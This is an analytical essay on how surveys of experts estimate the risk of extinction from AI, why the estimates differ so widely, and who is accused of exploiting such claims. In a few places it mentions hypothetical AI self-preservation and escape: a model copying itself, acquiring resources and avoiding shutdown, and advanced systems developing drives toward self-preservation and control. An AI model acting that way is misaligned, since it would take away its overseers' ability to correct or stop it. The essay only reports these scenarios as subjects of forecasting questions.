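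*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns against comparing risks in the "1 in X" form, because people can mistake a bigger X for a bigger risk and think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. A respondent who has to choose X could make the same mistake. For risks below 1%, however, the paper suggests that a count of people affected may be more useful than a percentage with decimals.

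Neither answer is clearly what people really believed. According to Morris, it has long been known that people treat a very unlikely event as impossible in most situations, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. A survey about extinction makes every respondent think about such an event. The institute planned to test whether skilled forecasters can tell very small probabilities apart, partly in simulated worlds where researchers know the right answer.

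Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubts that the same effect explains the median of 5% in her survey of experts. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she argues that someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they had all meant a tiny fraction of 1%. She adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of the others.

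Her first two arguments work well against the idea that people merely rounded up, but less well against anchoring, since a scale from 0 to 100 could lead someone with no firm opinion to answer 10% as easily as 1%. The third argument is ambiguous too, because people who find the danger plausible may spend more time thinking about it.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems reasonable, but even a much smaller effect could be large. If asking for odds lowered experts' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, an estimate of 2% would become 1 in 50,000.

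### Worry and probability

Knowing what worries a person most does not tell us how likely they think a particular harm is. Suppose that Ines, an invented researcher who works on synthetic speech, thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction within a century. Spread evenly, that risk is about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, per year. She also knows that criminals are using cloned voices to rob people now, and that her own work could help stop them. If asked what worries her most, she would therefore say fraud, even though she would still give a 5% chance of extinction if asked for a probability.

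If a hundred researchers each put the chance of extinction at 5% but worried more about something else, AI Impacts would report a median of 5%, and O'Donovan and colleagues would report that nobody's main worry was existential risk. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% might still name extinction as their main worry, because it would end everything they care about.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad long-run outcome at least a 5% chance, yet the scenario they most often rated as deserving serious concern was the spread of false information. Respondents also read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI system may deliver exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. More than half of those who answered called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they generally did not think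 it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude more from their 3% than the question allows. They write that it indicates researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. But Ines would count towards the 97% who named something else, and about half of the researchers in the same survey agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. The 3% is good evidence of what researchers have in mind when they think of AI's dangers.

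Even the ranking of worries depends on how researchers ask. O'Donovan and colleagues also had respondents tick the harms they expected from a list, and disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime were ticked most often. When the same people wrote their one main worry in their own words, only 4.0% of the answers concerned privacy, 1.2% security and 0.9% fraud. Some answers about crime will have been counted in the larger category of malicious use. But a list also reminds people of harms they recognise as real and would not have thought of first.

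### Who answers?

Most people invited to take a survey don't respond. If those who respond have different opinions from those who don't, the result has non-response bias, which a larger sample doesn't correct.

Critics suspect that the AI Impacts survey attracts people worried about AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports further objections to the group's funding and its questions. AI Impacts has taken money from funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly concentrated on existential risk from AI. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but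 regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen.

Grace replies in the FAQ that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please a funder. AI Impacts spends much of it on paying respondents $50 each, to reduce bias. Her reply is a fair answer to the suspicion that someone shaped the results to suit a funder, but it doesn't address the milder charge that funders interested in extinction will pay for surveys about extinction, and that newspapers then report on the topics those surveys cover.

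Dietterich objected in particular to questions that told people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. That criticism applies to the general question about the long run, but the three direct versions contained no such assumption, and their medians were just as high or higher. Half of the respondents also answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

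O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that it treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but defends collecting them. She argues that governments rely on guesses about the future whenever they decide to speed up or restrain a technology, and that they may do better with the guesses of many informed people than with those of whoever is in charge.

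The more technical dispute is over the response rate. Only 15% of those invited to take part in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) responded. When Grace posted a summary of the results on an online forum, a reader objected that researchers who are unconcerned about AI may not have opened the survey, and would probably have answered differently if they had. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't answer strangers' requests for more work. She told Scientific American that such surveys may attract junior people and those keen to be heard. She also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, an omission that a higher response rate would not have fixed.

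Grace replies that a review of 199 surveys suggested a response rate of about 10% is normal for a mailing list as large as hers. She adds that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few left when it did.

Grace's best evidence comes from a question about how much thought respondents had previously given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the answer you would expect from anyone who works on existential risk. Grace then looked only at respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" (the survey's example of "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this"). Their median for extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as the headline figure,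 so a crowd of campaigners cannot have produced that figure.

This leaves some room for doubt. People who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to be campaigners, but they are not a very good source on how large the danger is. And the people who ignored the invitation could differ from the rest for reasons unconnected with campaigning. They wouldn't have to differ by much. On the general question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Suppose that among the 85% who did not respond, the share would have been 48%. The share among everyone invited would then be:

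0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 48% = 49.5%

That is just under half, so the true median would be below 5%. It might still be 2% or 3%, which few people would find reassuring. The reported median has stayed steady from year to year, but it is less certain than that suggests.

AI Impacts did look for such differences. Women were about two thirds as likely to respond as invited researchers overall, and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so their absence would have made the survey look too optimistic. Paying more would be a more direct test. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the same critical reader suggested inviting a random 4,000 researchers and offering each about $100. The 2023 survey spent roughly $138,000 on payments, which at $100 each would buy 1,380 responses,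 about 35% of the 4,000. Grace accepts that paying some people much more than $50 would help measure the remaining bias.

Grace criticizes the London survey more harshly. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she puts its response rate at 4%, against 15% for her own, and says the London team reported no attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias and left out a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%. Both figures are correct. The 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, while Grace's 4% counts only those whose answers the team kept for its analysis (4.3% of the people invited).

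Grace's comparison is still a little unfair, because her own 15% includes everyone who answered any question. Of those AI Impacts invited, 14% reached the last question, compared with 5.3% for London. By that measure, AI Impacts' response rate was about two and a half times London's, whereas Grace's figures imply nearly four times.

Her other criticisms are only partly justified. She called the London team's choice of whom to survey opaque, but they explain in their 2026 paper that they invited people chosen at random from 165,226 authors. Unlike AI Impacts, they do not report comparing those who responded with those who didn't, though they acknowledge that some self-selection is likely. They offered no payment, so interest in the subject may have had more influence on who replied.

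Selection bias can be just as strong in a small, carefully recruited group. About 42% of the experts in Karger and colleagues' tournament said they had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and about a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out before the end. Some of the difference between the two groups' estimates of AI risk may reflect who was willing to spend months debating existential risks.

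### The 23% error

Researchers can also misreport an answer because they lose track of what they asked. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's first report on its expert panel stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The institute had actually asked what percentage of the panel's members would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of the progress made by then, so the 23% was a predicted share of votes.

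Yarrow Bouchard, a member of an online forum, spotted the problem, and titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, explained why the difference matters. Adapting titotal's numbers, suppose that an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects that if progress is rapid, 90% of the panel will say so, and that if it isn't, 20% will say so anyway. The share of votes that she should expect for "rapid" is:

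0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

So an expert who believes 23% should answer 36%. The calculation also works in reverse. On the same assumptions about the panel, an expert who answers 23% believes that the chance of rapid progress is only about 4%:

0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% ≈ 23%

The expert's best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. The institute squared each error, so her best answer was the average she expects, 36%. If it had scored the size of each error without squaring it, her best answer would have been 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

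Probably few panellists did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what panellists were being asked. At least one superforecaster admitted that he had misread it. The answers behind the 23% probably include both forecasts of a vote and estimates of the chance of rapid progress, and nobody can now separate them.

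The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. It also defended the question's design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes and check who forecast them well. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, added that the report's five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence and that the mistake did not affect them much. titotal accepted that this was one of 18 questions, but replied that it was among the few about AI progress as a whole and the one readers were most likely to quote. He proposed asking experts directly how likely rapid progress is, and asking about the votes separately.

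Bouchard also objected that the slowest scenario was far too ambitious for a lower limit, and the correction does not address this. The panel had to choose the best match among slow, moderate and rapid progress, and even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. An expert who expected less would still have had to choose "slow", and reading about the faster scenarios might have raised that expert's idea of what was normal.

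## Why do experts disagree so widely?

Wording explains only part of the spread, because experts who answer the same question still differ widely. Even the safety leaders' answers ran from 5% to 95%. Some experts may lack information that others have. Or they may have the same information but different views of how the world works, such as how quickly it changes or how far to trust a long argument. They may also believe what suits their interests or the people around them. Researchers have tested these explanations mainly by having people who disagree debate each other, then checking whether anyone changed their mind.

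### Four months of paid argument

The largest test was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and specialists in various dangers, first made forecasts privately and then debated them in teams online. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says that teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and that the winners received cash. Participants therefore had a good reason to share any facts that the other side lacked.

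The median AI specialist at first privately put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end, those estimates had fallen to 3% and 0.38%, so only the specialists had moved towards the other group. The gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the specialists' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger puts little weight on the narrowing, because AI safety was attracting more attention at the time, and that news, rather than any argument, may have reassured the specialists.

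Some debates stalled when a specialist cited a book by the philosopher Toby Ord and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion is not evidence. In others, a teammate changed a forecast after someone pointed out a forgotten fact. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement blamed the lack of progress on slow comment threads, the effort of reading other people's hasty notes, and team identities that may have made people stubborn.

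In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), suspect that participants were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They argue that the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The overestimate suggests that these people had spent a lot of time with like-minded people. The extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence, because anyone who expects the danger to begin when AI surpasses humans would honestly forecast a few ordinary years first.

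The groups were closer on what AI would be able to do. The specialists expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. They disagreed more about the consequences. The specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% or 3%. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. A general belief that civilisation is fragile would produce that pattern, whereas knowledge of AI would not.

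### Whose forecasts came true?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute compared those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what AI achieved.

| Achievement | Specialists | Superforecasters |
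|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

But the specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. The specialists had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate only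 where technology advanced quickly.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue.

We can't use this record to decide whom to trust on extinction. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk. A forecaster can predict exam scores well by extending a trend line, but extinction depends on what goals AI systems develop and how governments respond. The most and least worried participants also made similar short-range forecasts, so neither group could turn out much more accurate than the other.

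The results count against low estimates based on the belief that AI will improve slowly. Most superforecasters cannot have relied on that belief alone, since their median date for advanced AI was only 14 years later than the specialists'. The next large batch of questions is due in 2030.

### Eighty hours with the other side

Critics of the tournament suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for AI risk, or that the specialists had talked too much to people who agreed with them. In April and May 2023 the institute tested these suspicions with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to establish what evidence would change their minds.

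*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays on AI risk and questioned experts from organisations including the AI company DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's view.

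The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. These are the groups' median answers to that and some other questions:

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 25% | 0.10% |
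| The same, final forecast | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI surpasses people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes human life miserable within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

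Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how politicians and the public had responded to GPT-4, a powerful AI model that OpenAI had just released. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

Different expectations about the near future also explained little of the groups' disagreement. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 "cruxes", events by 2030 that might change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

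The sceptics' answers help to explain why the effect is so small. According to Karger, they gave such a finding a chance of about 1%, and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they could lower their estimate only to about 0.091% if the finding never came:

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.091% ≈ 0.1%

A sceptic could therefore be 99% confident of reaching 2030 with almost the same opinion.

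Assumptions about the longer run explained much more of the disagreement. The groups differed over how soon AI would far exceed people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their answers about the next thousand years were surprisingly close, though that question covered milder outcomes as well as a longer period. Many sceptics considered even their own low figures worrying, and one described a 1% risk as high.

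These assumptions rested on different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They were also readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* asked whether they trusted such arguments on every subject or only on AI risk, which might be special pleading, but the study's results cannot settle this.

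Each side also thought the other's story required too many things to happen. To the sceptics, extinction needed a whole series of things to go wrong, while some of the concerned group thought survival needed a whole series of things to go right. Suppose that there are five such conditions, each with an independent 50% chance. All five will be met with a probability of:

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03, or 3%

The probability of extinction is 3% if extinction requires all five steps, but 97% if survival requires all five. Two people can therefore agree on the chance of every step and still give estimates almost as far apart as Yampolskiy's and LeCun's.

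Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main problem, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments well. Another reader noticed, however, that the sceptics' summary omits the concerned group's point about everything having to go right. Eighty hours may be too few to change how someone frames a problem, but the study gives no reason to think another eighty would have resolved the disagreement.

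### A tool or an agent?

Most AI researchers have spent far less than 80 hours on the subject. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics and a tenth safety researchers. Field asked how much they agreed with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters.

In one cluster, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", people tended to believe that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the other, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Many people fit neither cluster neatly. Field reports that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in his detailed results), yet 43%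 thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that intelligent systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals. Only 21% knew it fairly well or better, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew less were less concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

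Field attributes some scepticism to not knowing the research. Someone who has never met the argument that a machine might resist being switched off could plausibly see no difficulty in switching it off. But concern could also lead people to the research, as in Grace's survey. Most of Field's safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded his study. That small group was both the best informed about safety and the most worried, and might account for much of the link between knowledge and concern. The link is weak in any case. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

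Field tried supplying information too. He gave each person one of four short texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a magazine article that did not mention extinction, and found no statistically clear change in opinion after any of them. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had read much more and barely changed their minds either. Lack of information may explain why many researchers have no firm view of extinction, but it doesn't explain why well-informed people disagree.

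Field acknowledges that non-response may have biased his results too, since only about one in ten of the people he invited took part. The most concerned respondents had gaps in their knowledge as well, and knew slightly less than the others about the practical side of machine learning.

### Loyalty and selection

Group loyalty is harder to test than knowledge, because people who agree with their friends may have chosen those friends for their views. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the events most likely to change participants' minds was learning that their own peers had changed theirs. This could reflect conformity, but the researchers think it more likely that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence. They could not separate the two explanations.

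Who chooses to take part can skew the estimates of both groups. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't join the tournament because they thought the risks were negligible and the specialists were wrong, so those who did join may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger suspects that some of the most worried specialists also stayed away, because they would rather spend the time reducing the danger than forecasting it.

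The two sides have different stakes. One reader of the adversarial collaboration pointed out that AI safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. This is a reason for suspicion, but not evidence that anyone's forecast is wrong. Money may also matter, though none of these studies measured its influence.

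### Should these probabilities guide policy?

If experts cannot persuade one another after months of effort, governments may wonder what to do with their numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think they should not use them at all to justify restricting AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that limits people's freedom must justify it without relying on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
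2. A forecaster can justify a probability only by pointing to similar past events, to a reliable theory or to a record of good judgement.
3. There are no past events similar enough to extinction caused by AI.
4. There is no theory from which anyone could calculate its probability.
5. No record of forecasts can show that a person is good at judging it.

Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Forecasters have compared AI with the extinction of animals and with the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither comparison shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Scientists can use physics to work out the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but forecasters have no comparable method for AI, because the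 danger depends on what people invent and what governments do.

Experts are left to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. A quarter of the tournament's AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero.

To show why track records don't help, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only one event in a hundred. On those events, the first forecaster's average advantage under a common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, is about 0.01. Over all events it is about:

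0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Luck also affects the scores, and its effect on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Detecting such a small advantage would take on the order of 1 / 0.0001², or 100 million, forecasts. Under the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, it would take about a trillion. So someone could exaggerate every remote danger by a factor of 10,000 and still have an excellent record.

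They also think the errors probably make the estimates too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and in AI safety circles a high p(doom) has become a way of showing commitment. They accept that there are reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find these reasons less persuasive. They hold that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom bears the burden of proof.

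Molly Hickman, who worked at the Forecasting Research Institute before joining the forecasting website Metaculus, replied, much as Grace does, that nobody can avoid such guesses. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), she points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they recommend policies compatible with "a range of possible estimates". Hickman asks how large the increase would be and which range they mean. Even doing nothing rests on a guess that the risk is small, and putting a number on that guess lets other people challenge it.

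One of her own examples shows both the benefit and the difficulty. She imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, and who sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. These figures contradict each other, because the cyberattack alone would contribute:

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

That is already ten times the sceptic's total. If the sceptic had said only that the risk was "tiny" and that a cyberattack would be "worrying", nobody could have found the mistake. But if a professional forecaster can make this mistake in a short essay, ministers are unlikely to handle such numbers well.

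A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a related objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and a sensible policy should work well whether the risk is high or negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor require only that it work well if the risk is negligible. Their claim that restrictions would make things worse also isn't supported by past cases, theory or a track record, so by the essay's own standards that claim should carry little weight.

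Karger suggests a more modest use of the figures, in which a government tests a policy against both 0.3% and 3%. If the policy makes sense at both, the dispute between superforecasters and specialists doesn't matter for that decision. If it makes sense at only one, the government knows that its case depends on the unresolved dispute. This avoids treating any estimate as a measurement. It helps less with a proposal such as halting AI development, which might look necessary at 3% and reckless at 0.3%. The decision then depends on which side bears the burden of proof.

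### Is the disagreement itself a warning?

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about how a machine will behave. They say practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that global nuclear war could be a catastrophe. Of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, Hinton and Bengio warn of superintelligence, while LeCun dismisses the danger.

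Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI can become dangerous while the science is still confused, because companies train ever more capable systems without understanding their inner workings. Other technologies are usually safer when they are immature. Engineers cannot build a nuclear bomb, for example, before physicists understand how it works. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that disagreement does not prove their thesis, and advise readers to judge the arguments for themselves.

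However, their comparison with nuclear weapons is uneven. The Manhattan Project's scientists would have agreed about what a nuclear war could do, but not about how likely one was. Experts still disagree about the likelihood, even though the physics is mature. In the 2022 tournament, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.074%, a ratio of about seven to one. The ratio for AI was about eight to one.

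## Who is accused of exploiting claims about AI risk, and what does the evidence show?

Estimates of the danger from AI differ a hundredfold, so almost anyone can find one that suits them. Critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger, either to impress customers and investors or to win rules that burden their rivals. Others accuse a few wealthy donors of funding alarming claims, or the industry's investors of funding reassuring ones. The tests from the opening section help to assess these accusations: whether speakers say the same thing in private, leave out qualifications they know about, or hide who pays.

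### Danger as advertising

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the story of AI-caused extinction on everyone else. He says technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions most people can't understand. On this account, a warning that the product could kill everyone works as praise, because only something very powerful could do that. Bareis and colleagues add that alarmist claims about what AI can do bring attention, political power and venture capital.

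Critics who accuse AI companies of exploiting claims about risk often cite OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a text-writing program. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Newspapers reported that the program was too dangerous to release, which gave it more publicity than most research gets. Nine months later OpenAI released the full version, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. These events are consistent with a publicity stunt, but also with a cautious company waiting to see whether people would misuse the program and releasing it after finding little evidence that they had.

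The accusation has less academic support than it appears to have. Bareis and colleagues make the point about venture capital in their introduction, citing earlier writers, but their review of 81 papers did not test it. They also name the investor Marc Andreessen among those who helped make existential risk central to American policy. But Andreessen gave $25 million to a political network that campaigns for light regulation, so the accusation seems to cover people with opposing aims.

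The usual reply is that many people who warn about AI have nothing to sell. Ball himself mentions that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. Fear can also be bad for business, since the same warning could attract investors and repel voters. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen says the companies underestimated how much people despise data centres and AI systems that will "maybe kill us all".

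The evidence on the first test, private belief, mostly favours the companies. Ball thinks the industry's leaders now seem to believe their own myth, which would make them mistaken but sincere. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at two of the leading companies and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone. The second test is harder to apply because a warning about future AI can be mistaken for a boast about the model now on sale unless the company makes clear which systems it means. The third test hardly matters here because chief executives' financial ties to their companies are well known.

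### Rules that burden rivals

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". According to 404 Media, he wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's fears. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

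Regulatory capture happens when a company gets the authorities to make or apply rules in its favour. If a safety law cost every AI developer $2 million a year, a start-up with revenue of $10 million would pay 20% of its revenue. Anthropic, whose revenue had reached an annual rate of $7 billion by October 2025, would pay about 0.03%. A large company might therefore welcome such a law despite the cost, because it would hurt smaller rivals more.

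Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics" (quoted in Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025). According to a summary by AllMind AI, he also cited the start-up exemptions in the regulation Anthropic supported, the company's work with start-ups, and its refusal to serve Chinese-controlled businesses even though this cost it revenue.

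The exemptions are the strongest part of the answer, because they remove the mechanism that Sacks described. In the example above, an exempt start-up pays nothing. But the exemptions don't protect every competitor. In a July 2026 dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, Amodei denied wanting a ban. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, a crackdown on the use of leading models to train new ones, and controls on chips, according to Capital Brief. He has a safety argument for each proposal, but each would also hinder some of Anthropic's competitors.

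Private statements could settle whether AI companies call for heavy rules to crush their rivals. The best-known gap between what an AI company said in public and in private is some evidence against that motive. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked American senators to create an agency that would license powerful AI systems. The following month *Time* published documents showing that in 2022 OpenAI had urged European officials to soften their draft AI law, arguing that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. A company trying to crush its rivals with heavy rules would have no obvious reason to ask for softer ones. Altman could also believe that future systems need a licence and GPT-3 did not. Still, a senator who heard only his public appeal would have had a misleading picture of what OpenAI was asking governments to do.

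Nothing comparable has emerged about Anthropic, so Sacks's charge remains an inference from who would benefit. The same inference could be made about Sacks, because he is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists make money from the start-ups that he says regulation is damaging.

### The donors behind the warnings

The third accusation concerns Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and a few other funders close to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's main donor is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied effective altruism's campaigns, told Scientific American that more and more people were reconsidering "letting effective altruism set the agenda" for the AI industry and its regulation.

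The case rests on the same funder supporting research, advocacy, journalism and policy advice. Open Philanthropy has funded AI Impacts' surveys and the adversarial collaboration. It has also funded the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction and helped to draft California's SB 1047, according to Bareis and colleagues. It has supported the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters in newsrooms. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that it was also paying the salaries of advisers on AI in Congress and government departments through an organisation called Horizon.

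Shared funding can be a problem even without a conspiracy. A legislator might read a survey, a newspaper article and a draft bill, discuss them with an adviser, and believe she had four independent reasons to worry. If one donor had supported all four, she would have less evidence than she thought, because their agreement might reflect the donor's choice of whom to support rather than the facts.

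The recipients reply that grants do not determine their conclusions, and some evidence supports them. Katja Grace told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to destroy humanity, and that her colleagues' beliefs were "more all over the place than people think". The researchers in the adversarial collaboration published the sceptics' final median of 0.12%, although that result did little to support their funder's worry about extinction. This evidence does not answer the milder charge that funders choose which questions researchers ask.

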